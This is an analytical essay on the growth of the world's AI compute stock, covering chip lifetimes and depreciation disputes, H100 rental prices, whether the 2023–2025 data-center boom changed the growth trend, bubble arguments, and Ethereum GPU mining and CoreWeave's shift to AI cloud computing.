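Owners often retire chips that still work. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's Azure had retired the V100 a year earlier, eight years after its launch. Zeoli notes that neither company retired the chips because they had stopped working. These ages are counted from each model's launch, but the average chip is younger than its model. A V100 that Azure installed in 2020 would have served only five years.

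The disagreement over how long chips last hardly matters for the size of the stock. If the stock grows 2.5 times a year, scrapping every chip after five years would remove 1% of it, and scrapping every chip after three years would remove 6%. If it grew 1.3 times a year, the same policies would remove 27% and 46%, and chip life would be one of the main facts an analyst needed.

### The dispute over depreciation

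How long chips last already matters a great deal to the companies that own them. A company spreads a chip's cost over the years it expects to use it and deducts a portion, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Under the usual straight-line method, the portions are equal, so a $40,000 chip reduces annual profit by $10,000 over four years or $5,000 over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profits now and lowers them later.

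Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in late 2025 that the large technology companies depreciate their servers over too many years. Duprey (2026) explains his argument in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*. Microsoft and Alphabet now depreciate some classes of servers over four to six years, while Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months, and Burry thinks each new generation shortens the economic life of the previous one. He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

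A rough calculation shows that sums of this size are plausible if the assumed chip lives really are too long. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. Spreading that cost over six years gives $33 billion of depreciation a year, while spreading it over three gives $65 billion. The 2025 chips alone would then account for almost $100 billion of understated cost in the three years Burry considered.

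Most of the replies cite old chips that are still busy. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August 2026 that the company's chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Both have a financial interest in the answer, as does Burry, who bets on falling share prices.

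Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that a company's accounts can be wrong even if its old chips work well. One of his measures is replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing capability today. At the prices given earlier, a B200 costs $37,000 and has the capacity of 2.53 H100s, so new compute equal to one H100 costs about $14,600. Under six-year straight-line depreciation, a two-year-old H100 that cost $25,000 is still worth about $16,700 in the accounts. This gap is modest, but the true gap is larger because the old chip has fewer years left and uses more electricity for the same work.

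Zeoli accepts depreciating chips over six years but objects to charging the same amount each year. His example is an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time at market rates. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the remaining three years, half of the six-year total of $101,000 arrives in the first two years. Straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year, which is 21% of the cash earned in year one and 56% in year six.

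Straight-line depreciation charges too little for young chips and too much for old ones. These errors would cancel out in a fleet with equal numbers of chips of every age, but fast growth keeps the fleet young. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation takes 40% of a fleet's cash when the fleet isn't growing and 31% when it grows 50% a year. Part of the cloud companies' current margins therefore depends on continued growth and would disappear in a slowdown. This seems to me the best-supported version of the complaint, because it holds even if every chip lasts the full six years.

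### What old chips rent for

Rental prices are the best public evidence of what an old chip is worth. The figures below combine Zeoli's history of H100 rents with two news reports from autumn 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives prices from the compute-trading platform Ornn, and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares prices paid with prices advertised.

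| Date | Type of price | H100, dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Market rent | over 8 |
| Mid-2024 | Spot | 4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Spot | 3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | 1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | 2.35 |
| September 7, 2026 | Ornn | 3.28 |
| September 14, 2026 | Spot | 2.75 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Transactions | 2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised | 3.53 |

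The apparent doubling of H100 rental prices between October 2025 and September 2026 is partly due to comparing different types of price. Like-for-like prices rose 38% in five months for one-year contracts and 22% in a month on Ornn. Either increase counts against the prediction that the H100 would become nearly worthless once Blackwell arrived. In early September, an H100 rented for about half the price of a B200 but had only 40% of its 8-bit speed, so it was more expensive per unit of peak capacity.

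A shortage explains much of this, since companies that could not get enough Blackwells turned to Hoppers. Memory also affects rental prices, and the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, rented for 39% more.

Amazon's cloud service offered the A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space in a data center. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the model will be nine years old.

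So a life of six years was not too long for the A100, but it is still unclear whether it is too long for newer chips. The Nvidia chips installed by the end of 2020 had only about 1% as much capacity as all those sold by the end of 2025, and they aged during an exceptional shortage. The chips that account for most of the money at stake are one or two years old. They will age in a market with far more compute, and Duprey notes that Rubin's arrival could weaken demand for them.

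The shortage may already be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in late 2026. Neither a few weeks of falling rents nor the increases earlier in the year are enough to show whether Burry is right. A better test will be the price at which customers renew their H100 contracts, especially where buyer and seller do not depend on each other. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) warns that CoreWeave's renewals may be hard to interpret for this reason, because Microsoft provided 67% of its revenue in 2025 and also competes with it.

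### Why a tiny share can still earn money

A chip's share of the stock falls as other chips are added, but its owner still profits as long as its rent exceeds its running cost. Buying another million Blackwells doesn't reduce the work an A100 can do in an hour, so it affects the A100's owner only by pushing down rents. Demand for compute has grown fast enough to keep those rents well above $0.40.

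Even a tiny share can also be a large amount of hardware. Volta's 2% of the Nvidia stock at the end of 2024 equaled 23 copies of Summit, the leading supercomputer of early 2019. There is plenty of work for such chips, since many jobs need neither the newest hardware nor thousands of linked GPUs. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, support demand for older GPUs. It puts the cost of running them on rented hardware at $0.12 to $0.35 per million tokens of output if the chips are always busy. (Ornn sells data on GPU prices.)

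An owner with spare space and power should keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. If power is scarce, the old chip also has to earn more than a new one would with the same power. Three A100s have the same power rating as one B200, 1,200 watts. At the rents above, the three bring in $3.06 to $4.74 an hour and the B200 brings in $6.75. At 70% utilization, replacing them would raise revenue by about $12,000 to $23,000 a year. The extra revenue would cover the B200's $37,000 price in roughly one and a half to three years, not counting its server or any new cooling. An operator that cannot get more power may therefore scrap A100s that are still profitable.

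## Whether the 2023 to 2025 data-center boom was a break in the trend

The boom produced a jump in sales of AI computing power, but there is little sign that it permanently raised the growth rate. Nvidia's sales of computing power grew about 2.5-fold a year before the boom, stalled in 2022, and then grew very fast for three years, which brought them back near their earlier trend.

### How the boom unfolded

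OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Nvidia had begun shipping the H100 by October 2022, and by January 2023 it was earning far more from the H100 than from the A100, according to You et al. Cloud companies and AI developers wanted more H100s than Nvidia could deliver, and there were reports of a widespread shortage in 2023.

The next table shows Nvidia's data-center revenue. The figures for the first three years come from You and colleagues, and the figure for the last comes from TechRepublic's *The $120 Billion AI Machine* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January, so fiscal 2024 is roughly calendar 2023.

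| Fiscal year | Data-center revenue | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | 1.4 |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | 3.2 |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | 2.4 |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | 1.7 |

Much of the money came from a few cloud companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the trade site Tom's Hardware. That figure includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by a fairly steady 70% a year and were planning similar growth for 2026. At that rate, these four would spend about $700 billion in 2026.

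Advanced packaging, which mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a very densely wired base, was one of two manufacturing steps that limited how fast Nvidia could respond. In September 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in packaging rather than in the chips themselves. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to last another year and a half.

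The other was high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix, the leading supplier, said in May 2024 that it had sold all of that year's output and nearly all of the next year's. Demand for this memory grows even when the number of AI chips does not, because newer chips each use more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a B300 has nearly 290.

During such shortages, sales reflect what factories could make, which may be less than customers wanted. Orders that Nvidia couldn't fill in 2023 could become sales in 2024, so the shortages probably made the 2023 jump smaller and the growth after it faster.

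### Three meanings of a break

On a logarithmic scale, steady growth is a straight line. A boom that begins at time *T* can change the line for additions in two ways:

ln(additions) = *a* + *bt* before the boom

ln(additions) = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*) after it begins

The term *c* is a one-time jump that multiplies additions by *e*<sup>c</sup> without changing their growth rate. The term *d* is a lasting change in the growth rate, from a factor of *e*<sup>b</sup> a year to *e*<sup>b+d</sup>.

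A third possible break is faster growth of the stock, though a one-time jump in additions can also cause this temporarily. Suppose additions and the stock both grow 2.5-fold a year, and additions then jump by an extra 40% once. The stock grows 3.1-fold in the year of the jump, 2.7-fold in the next and 2.6-fold in the third, gradually approaching 2.5-fold again. A year or two of faster growth in the stock is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change.

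### The jump in additions

Measured by Nvidia's sales, there was clearly a jump in 2023. The company sold about 77,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, 5.8 times as many. Fourth-quarter sales then rose 2.75-fold to 1.24 million in 2024 and 2.4-fold to 2.96 million in 2025.

However, the starting point was unusually low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's A100 sales fell from 215,000 chips in the third quarter of 2022 to 113,000 in the fourth, when it sold only about 32,000 of the new H100s. The computing capacity Nvidia sold each quarter had hardly grown since the spring, when it was 71,000 H100-equivalents.

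Annual totals depend less on one weak quarter and can be extended further back. Epoch AI assumes that chips are first used three months after they are sold, so the increase in installed stock from the end of March 2020 to the end of March 2021 approximates the capacity Nvidia sold in 2020. The table uses this method up to 2021 and Epoch's sales data from 2022, adding an estimate for January 2022, which the sales data omit.

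| Year | Nvidia sales (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth factor | If sales had grown 2.5-fold a year from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 41 | – | – |
| 2020 | 112 | 2.8 | – |
| 2021 | 248 | 2.2 | 248 |
| 2022 | 292 | 1.2 | 620 |
| 2023 | 1,096 | 3.7 | 1,550 |
| 2024 | 3,324 | 3.0 | 3,870 |
| 2025 | 8,927 | 2.7 | 9,670 |

From 2019 to 2021, sales grew by an average factor of 2.5 a year. In 2022 they were less than half of what that rate implied. They recovered to 71% of the earlier path in 2023, 86% in 2024 and 92% in 2025. Over the six years from 2019 to 2025, the average growth factor was also 2.5 a year. Although sales rose sharply from their 2022 level, the boom looks like a recovery toward the 2019 to 2021 trend.

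This result depends on the assumed earlier rate. If the underlying rate was 2.2, as in 2021, sales in 2025 were 54% above the old path rather than 8% below it. The change of method between 2021 and 2022 could also have made the slump look deeper than it was. But Nvidia's data-center revenue confirms a slowdown. It grew only 41% in fiscal 2023, from $10.6 billion, and most of the chips Nvidia sold in that period were A100s, which had been on the market since 2020.

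### The growth rate of additions

The faster growth did not last. Nvidia's yearly sales grew 3.7-fold, then 3.0-fold, then 2.7-fold, approaching the pre-boom average. The estimate for all the major companies since 2024 is a doubling every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year.

The data show no evidence of a lasting rise in the growth rate of additions, but they are too few to rule out a small one. Only two yearly growth factors precede the slump, and they differ from each other by more than any plausible lasting change. A rise in the yearly factor from 2.3 to 2.5, for example, would be undetectable in such a short series, but over ten years it would more than double the final level of additions.

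### The growth rate of the stock

Epoch's two methods give different estimates of how Nvidia's installed stock changed during the boom. The first column below comes from the series based on known clusters. The second starts with the stock in early 2022 and adds Nvidia's later sales, with a three-month delay.

| Year | Growth factor from clusters | Growth factor from sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.5 | – |
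| 2021 | 2.4 | – |
| 2022 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 2025 | – | 2.9 |

The cluster series grew most slowly in the year that sales surged. Sales were still small relative to the stock, chips took time to install, and the series probably overstated the stock at the start of the year.

With a three-month delay between sale and use, the chips that began running in 2023 were those Nvidia sold from October 2022 to September 2023, about 723,000 H100-equivalents. That period includes the last quarter of 2022, when Nvidia sold 77,000, only about an eighth of what was already running. It excludes the 450,000 sold in the last quarter of 2023, 41% of that year's total, which began running in 2024. These two effects alone would make growth in 2023 moderate, at about 2.2-fold.

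The rest of the gap comes from the high starting point of the cluster series. The sales-based figures are more believable here because they fit the weak revenue of 2022.

On the sales-based figures, the stock grew 2.9-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2.4- to 2.5-fold a year in 2020 and 2021. But growth was slower in 2022 and 2023. From the end of 2021 to the end of 2025, the stock of Nvidia compute grew 33-fold, an average of 2.4-fold a year, almost exactly the rate of 2020 and 2021.

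The world's total stock also grew faster than usual in 2025, tripling while additions grew 2.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that not all of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of that year were running. About 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two.

The slowdown to about 2.6-fold expected for 2026, if additions keep growing 2.5-fold, would match the pattern of a one-time jump.

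The leading AI supercomputers provide a partly independent check, because their growth does not depend on Nvidia's revenue. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that their performance grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, which includes years before and after ChatGPT's release. Ownership changed much more than the growth rate did, with companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rising from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

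### How much spending the trend required

The boom probably kept the growth rate from falling. Had spending on Nvidia's data-center products continued to rise 41% a year, as in fiscal 2023, and had performance per dollar improved at its long-run rate of 32%, additions would have grown by:

1.41 × 1.32 = 1.9 times a year

At that pace, Nvidia's cumulative sales, including chips sold before 2022, would have reached about 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the actual total of about 14 million. The stock's growth factor would have been approaching 1.9 instead of 2.5.

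This comparison may understate how much revenue would have grown without ChatGPT. Some customers may have been delaying purchases in late 2022 until they could buy H100s, in which case revenue would have picked up anyway. But only an extraordinary recovery would have matched the actual growth. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose 13-fold in the three fiscal years after 2023, or about 2.35-fold a year.

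The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, much faster than the 70% annual growth in spending, because Blackwell chips gave buyers far more computing power per dollar. Such gains are uneven from year to year, but Epoch AI uses an improvement of about 30% a year. Combined with 70% more spending, that would raise additions to the stock 2.2-fold (1.7 × 1.3). Epoch AI's own forecast is a range of two to three times.

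Spending sped up again in the first half of 2026, while performance per dollar levelled off. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 93% from a year earlier in the quarter that ended in January 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) and 75% in the same quarter a year later (Nvidia's January 2026 results). In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it grew 117%, to $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026).

At the prices in Epoch's January data, $100,000 bought 5.8 H100-equivalents of Nvidia's product mix in the second quarter of 2025. The same amount buys 5.9 if spent entirely on B300s. The 8-bit capacity Nvidia sold therefore probably grew about as fast as its revenue in the year to July 2026, or 2.2-fold, which is below the trend. Google's shipped TPU capacity roughly tripled over a similar period, which helped make up the difference.

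### The case that it is a bubble

A bubble here means that companies are buying more capacity than their customers will ever pay for. The financial evidence for one is Epoch AI's June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep building.

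The boom is also large relative to the whole economy. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its previous share. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was a larger contribution than information technology made at the peak of the dot-com boom.

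Zitron (2026) raises a different objection in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, arguing that many of the chips sold are sitting uninstalled in warehouses. If so, sales data overstate the growth of usable compute, and buyers may eventually stop ordering more.

A large number of idle chips does not prove this by itself, because fast growth leaves many chips idle even when every installation goes to plan. By Epoch's figures, an ordinary delay of one or two quarters meant that 4 to 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. A lengthening delay would be a better warning sign. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed that its installation time fell from about three months in May 2025 to a matter of weeks late that year. But CoreWeave is only one company, and Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, for example when Nvidia sells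 to a server manufacturer.

Satellite images also can't yet show whether the boom was a break in the trend, because the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

### The reply from demand

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the worry about his customers' finances. Asked about their cash flow, he said that a company without compute cannot generate tokens and so cannot increase its revenue (Fortune, 2026). That is true of companies selling AI services, but it doesn't show that the revenue will exceed the cost of the chips. Huang also has an obvious interest in customers continuing to buy them.

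Usage figures are better evidence. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all AI providers together, had been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them had been growing 3.4-fold a year. At those rates, demand would soon exceed supply, if it had not already.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Tokens are not a constant unit of work, since a small model uses far less computing per token than a large one. Supply was also not clearly short when Epoch made the estimate. Epoch put demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, while the Blackwell chips alone could produce up to 20 billion with short prompts. A shortage was already plausible only for very long prompts, which reduced the chips' capacity to 500 million.

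Spending by AI developers does not depend on how tokens are counted. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's annualized revenue also rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is still small beside worldwide AI capital spending, which was approaching $1 trillion a year.

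Demand also extends well beyond the few developers that get the most attention. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest runs established services, such as the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements. If OpenAI had closed and nobody had taken over its chips, the loss would have equaled about two months of growth in the world's stock.

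Contracts already signed make a sudden stop in construction less likely. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) counted slightly under $1 trillion of binding data-center leases signed between January and mid-October 2026. They forecast that builders would add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, about as much as the world had built through 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts. Construction already under way partly supports the higher forecast, since 40 campuses due in 2027 account for more than 24 gigawatts and most are over half finished. But SemiAnalysis, which published that forecast, sells the data behind it, and a lease commits a tenant to pay without guaranteeing that the tenant's own customers will pay.

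Even 50 gigawatts might not be enough to keep additions growing 2.5-fold a year. That rate implies sales of about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 82 million in 2027. If a data center needs twice the rated power of its chips, 50 gigawatts can support B300s equivalent to about 45 million H100s. Supporting 82 million would require chips with 1.8 times the B300's speed per watt, a gain as large as the one from the A100 to the H100. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors may replace data centers as the main bottleneck in 2027 or 2028. The boom would then be limited by the same kind of shortage as at its start.

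### What a bust would do to the growth rate

Even if the skeptics are right that companies overpaid for chips, the chips will still exist. If one of those companies goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell the chips to someone who will run them. A bust would therefore slow the growth of the stock of compute without shrinking it much, if at all.

The table shows what different levels of spending in 2027 would mean. It assumes a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, additions of 33 million during that year, a 40% improvement in performance per dollar and no retirements.

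| Spending in 2027, compared with 2026 | Additions (million H100-equivalents) | Growth factor of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times as much | 83 | 2.6 |
| Unchanged | 46 | 1.9 |
| Half as much | 23 | 1.4 |
| One tenth as much | 5 | 1.1 |

If spending stopped growing, the stock of AI compute would still nearly double in 2027. If spending halved, the stock would grow 1.4-fold, about as fast as the chips themselves improve. Lower chip prices would offset part of the fall in spending, and Nvidia's margins leave it a lot of room to cut them. A bust could also increase the compute available to some users for a time, as owners of idle chips rented them out cheaply.

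## Cryptocurrency mining as rival and forerunner

Cryptocurrency mining is an earlier case of chip demand that grew very fast and then collapsed. In May 2022, the graphics cards mining Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had about as much theoretical 16-bit computing power as all of Nvidia's installed data-center chips. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using them. Almost none of those cards became part of the AI compute stock, but some mining companies moved into AI computing and used their grid connections for it.

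### Why Ethereum used GPUs and Bitcoin did not

Miners of a proof-of-work currency compete to guess a number that solves a puzzle. Whoever succeeds adds the next block of transactions to the currency's shared ledger and earns new coins. Since the guesses are random, a miner's income depends on how many guesses they make per second, called the hash rate.

Each guess in Bitcoin mining takes a short, fixed series of logic operations and almost no memory, so engineers can fill a chip with copies of one circuit that performs them. A leading Bitcoin mining machine in 2020 made 110 trillion guesses a second, tens of thousands of times as many as a gaming card. These single-purpose chips, called ASICs, can't run neural networks, so Bitcoin miners competed with AI developers for factory capacity, and later for electricity, but not for chips.

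Ethereum's puzzle, Ethash, was designed to resist ASICs. Each guess required 64 reads of 128 bytes from random places in a dataset that had grown to about 5 gigabytes by 2022, so the speed of a card's memory set the limit:

guesses per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Nvidia's RTX 3070, a gaming card from 2020, can read 448 gigabytes a second, enough for about 55 million guesses a second. Miners got about 60 million by running the memory faster than its rating. Custom chips needed equally fast memory, so they offered much less of an advantage than in Bitcoin mining. A few companies sold Ethereum ASICs anyway, but *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) found that most mining used GPUs.

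The formula also explains why miners bought gaming cards rather than data-center chips. An A100 has about 3.5 times the memory bandwidth of an RTX 3070 but cost roughly 20 times as much.

### The shortages and Nvidia's response

The price of Ethereum's coin rose from about $10 at the start of 2017 to over $1,300 a year later, and miners bought gaming cards faster than shops could restock them. After a slump, the same thing happened in late 2020. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) reported that mining profits had pushed card prices well above suggested retail in 2021.

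Miners and the pandemic's demand for home computers both contributed to the second shortage. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all GPUs produced between October 2020 and March 2022. Ethereum's hash rate rose from 643 trillion guesses a second in May 2021 to about 1,070 trillion a year later, an increase equal to the output of 7 million RTX 3070s.

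Nvidia tried to sell to miners without losing its gaming customers. It introduced mining cards with no display outputs in 2017 and a second line, called CMP, in 2021. It also began selling gaming cards that halved their hash rate when they detected Ethereum mining, which doubled the time a miner needed to recover the price. But Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that removed it completely.

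Nvidia's mining cards supplied only a small share of Ethereum's mining capacity. McDonald notes that Nvidia reported $526 million in sales of the cards. At the price one large miner paid for its GPUs, that sum would have bought enough capacity for about 28 trillion guesses a second, under 3% of Ethereum's peak.

In May 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over its disclosures about sales of gaming cards to miners in the earlier boom. According to the SEC (2022), Nvidia knew that mining was driving much of the growth in its gaming sales but did not tell investors in two quarterly reports for fiscal 2018. ZDNet's *SEC issues Nvidia $5.5m fine over inadequate cryptomining disclosures* cites the regulator's finding that senior managers wanted to capture the demand from miners while protecting the gaming business from it. Nvidia neither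 admitted nor denied the findings.

Nvidia booked these cards as gaming revenue, so they do not inflate estimates of the AI stock based on data-center revenue. The shortage probably didn't hold back the data-center stock much either. Samsung made the chips for Nvidia's 2020 gaming cards, while TSMC made the A100, so a miner's RTX 3070 did not take production capacity from the A100. The shortage hurt gamers, as well as students and small research groups who trained models on gaming cards.

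### The size of Ethereum's fleet

Nobody counted the cards, but the total hash rate can be calculated from the puzzle's difficulty and the time between blocks. Kiffer and colleagues put it at 874 trillion guesses a second on September 7, 2022, 18.6% below the record set a few months earlier. The record was therefore about 1,070 trillion.

The speed of a typical card depends on the mix. McDonald reports statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining computers, for November 2021. Nvidia made 55% of the cards. The RTX 3070 accounted for 17% of the Nvidia cards, and the Radeon RX 580, which makes about 30 million guesses a second, for 33% of the AMD cards. As a simplification, let the RTX 3070 stand for every Nvidia card and the RX 580 for every AMD card:

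average hash rate = 0.55 × 60 million + 0.45 × 30 million = 46.5 million guesses per second

number of cards = 1,070 trillion ÷ 46.5 million ≈ 23 million

average 16-bit speed = 0.55 × 41 trillion + 0.45 × 6 trillion ≈ 25 trillion FLOP/s

capacity = 23 million × 25 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s

| Assumed fleet | Cards (million) | Total 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| All RX 580 | 36 | 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
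| Mixed, as above | 23 | 5.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| All RTX 3070 | 18 | 7.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Estimates of electricity use give nearly the same number of cards. McDonald calculates that the network's power demand peaked at 3.3 gigawatts on May 13, 2022. The median card in his data has a reported draw of 109 watts, or about 145 watts including losses, cooling and the rest of the computer. Dividing 3.3 gigawatts by 145 watts gives about 23 million cards. Both calculations use the same total hash rate, so the comparison only checks the assumption about the card.

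The mixed estimate is probably somewhat high. Many of the Nvidia cards were older models without tensor cores, and if half of them were, the total falls to between 4 and 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Accounting for ASICs would lower it further. But the RTX 3070 also has a less precise 16-bit mode that is twice as fast, and counting that would raise the mixed estimate to 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

At its peak, the mining fleet had roughly two thirds of the computing power of Nvidia's data-center stock at the end of 2022, which was about 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The spring of 2022 is a fairer comparison. Nvidia's stock was then only about half as large, so the two were similar in size.

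### Why the cards were of little use for large models

Both cards in the estimate have 8 gigabytes of memory, while an A100 has 40 or 80. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so storing them would have taken 44 cards. Training in a common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips also store intermediate results for each weight. That would have taken 350 cards, not counting the memory needed to process text.

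The links between cards were an even bigger obstacle. A miner's card only receives a new puzzle now and then and sends back an occasional answer, so miners plugged six or more cards into a cheap motherboard through connectors that carry at most about 1 gigabyte a second. An A100 can send 300 gigabytes a second to the other A100s in its server.

Suppose miners had tried to train a 300-million-weight model, small enough to fit on each card. In the usual method, each card processes different text, and then all the cards average their results. With 2,000 tokens per card, an RTX 3070 running at 40% of its peak would finish its arithmetic in about 0.2 seconds. It would then take 1.2 seconds to send about 1.2 gigabytes and receive as much, so the arithmetic units would be idle 85% of the time. Giving each card more text per step would reduce the idle time, but with thousands of cards the total would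 soon exceed what a small model can usefully learn from in one step.

That example assumes the cards are in one building. Over a home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits a second, sending 1.2 gigabytes takes about a minute and a half. Mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and share the rewards, had servers in Asia, Europe and North America. In one pool's data, computers with around six cards or more supplied 74% of the hash rate. That rules out a fleet made up mostly of single gaming PCs, but it doesn't show how many of those computers were housed together in large halls.

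Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers also prohibited their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The owner of a data center full of RTX 3070s used for mining therefore could not switch them to AI under that license.

The cards suited many smaller jobs well. Eight gigabytes of memory is enough to generate images with Stable Diffusion, an open model released in August 2022, or to run a language model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. These jobs need no communication between cards, so slow links don't matter.

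### Where the cards went after September 2022

On September 15, 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which selects participants to add blocks based on the coins they have deposited instead of the guesses they make. The switch, known as the Merge, immediately ended mining on the network.

Many miners switched their cards to mining other currencies. The guess rate on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with nearly the same puzzle, rose from 50 trillion a second to 308 trillion. Kiffer and colleagues converted the hash rates of 20 currencies to a common scale and found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved by the day of the switch. *Proof of Work Mining Craters After Ethereum's Merge*, by Haig, put the share at less than a third a few days later, as would be expected because the spike faded quickly.

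The smaller currencies could not support that many miners. A currency pays out a roughly fixed number of coins a day however many cards take part, so each new card reduces the earnings of the rest. Five months after the Merge, miners earned about an eighth as much per guess as they had on Ethereum, and the remaining mining power was at least 12% of Ethereum's.

If each card made 46.5 million guesses a second, the network had about 19 million cards just before the switch, so as many as 16 or 17 million may have left mining. Haig valued the displaced hardware at $5 billion, or around $265 a card. Nobody tracked where it went. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* (2022) reported that many owners had sold early and that many cards had halved in price since the start of that year. Other owners rented their cards out through online marketplaces. Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, said they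 were moving GPUs to AI and scientific computing, and both reported heavy losses.

OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven weeks later. If old mining cards had been a good substitute for data-center chips, the 2023 shortage of H100s would have been much milder, because more than ten million GPUs had just become available at low prices.

### CoreWeave's move from mining to cloud computing

CoreWeave has benefited more from its mining past than any other company. According to Contrary Research, its founders, who had traded energy futures, bought their first GPU in 2016 to try mining. In September 2017 they started a company called Atlantic Crypto in a New Jersey garage. Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Files for IPO* dates the company's move to cloud computing to about 2019 or 2020. The Merge therefore did not cause the move, though The Block reports that CoreWeave concentrated more on AI once it could no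 longer mine Ethereum.

| Year | CoreWeave revenue |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $229 million |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | over $5 billion |

The figures to 2024 come from Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025), and the last comes from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave had more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025).

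That growth came from new data-center chips rather than old mining cards. CoreWeave bought the chips from Nvidia, largely with borrowed money, and Fortune (2025) reported that it had raised $12.9 billion of debt backed by its assets by the end of 2024. Its mining experience probably carried over, since its staff already knew how to run thousands of GPUs around the clock and find cheap power for them.

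### From mining sites to AI data centers

Bitcoin miners had electricity to offer, though no GPUs. A new site may wait years for a large grid connection. A mining company already has the connection, the transformers and the land, and it can switch off its machines when it finds a better-paying tenant.

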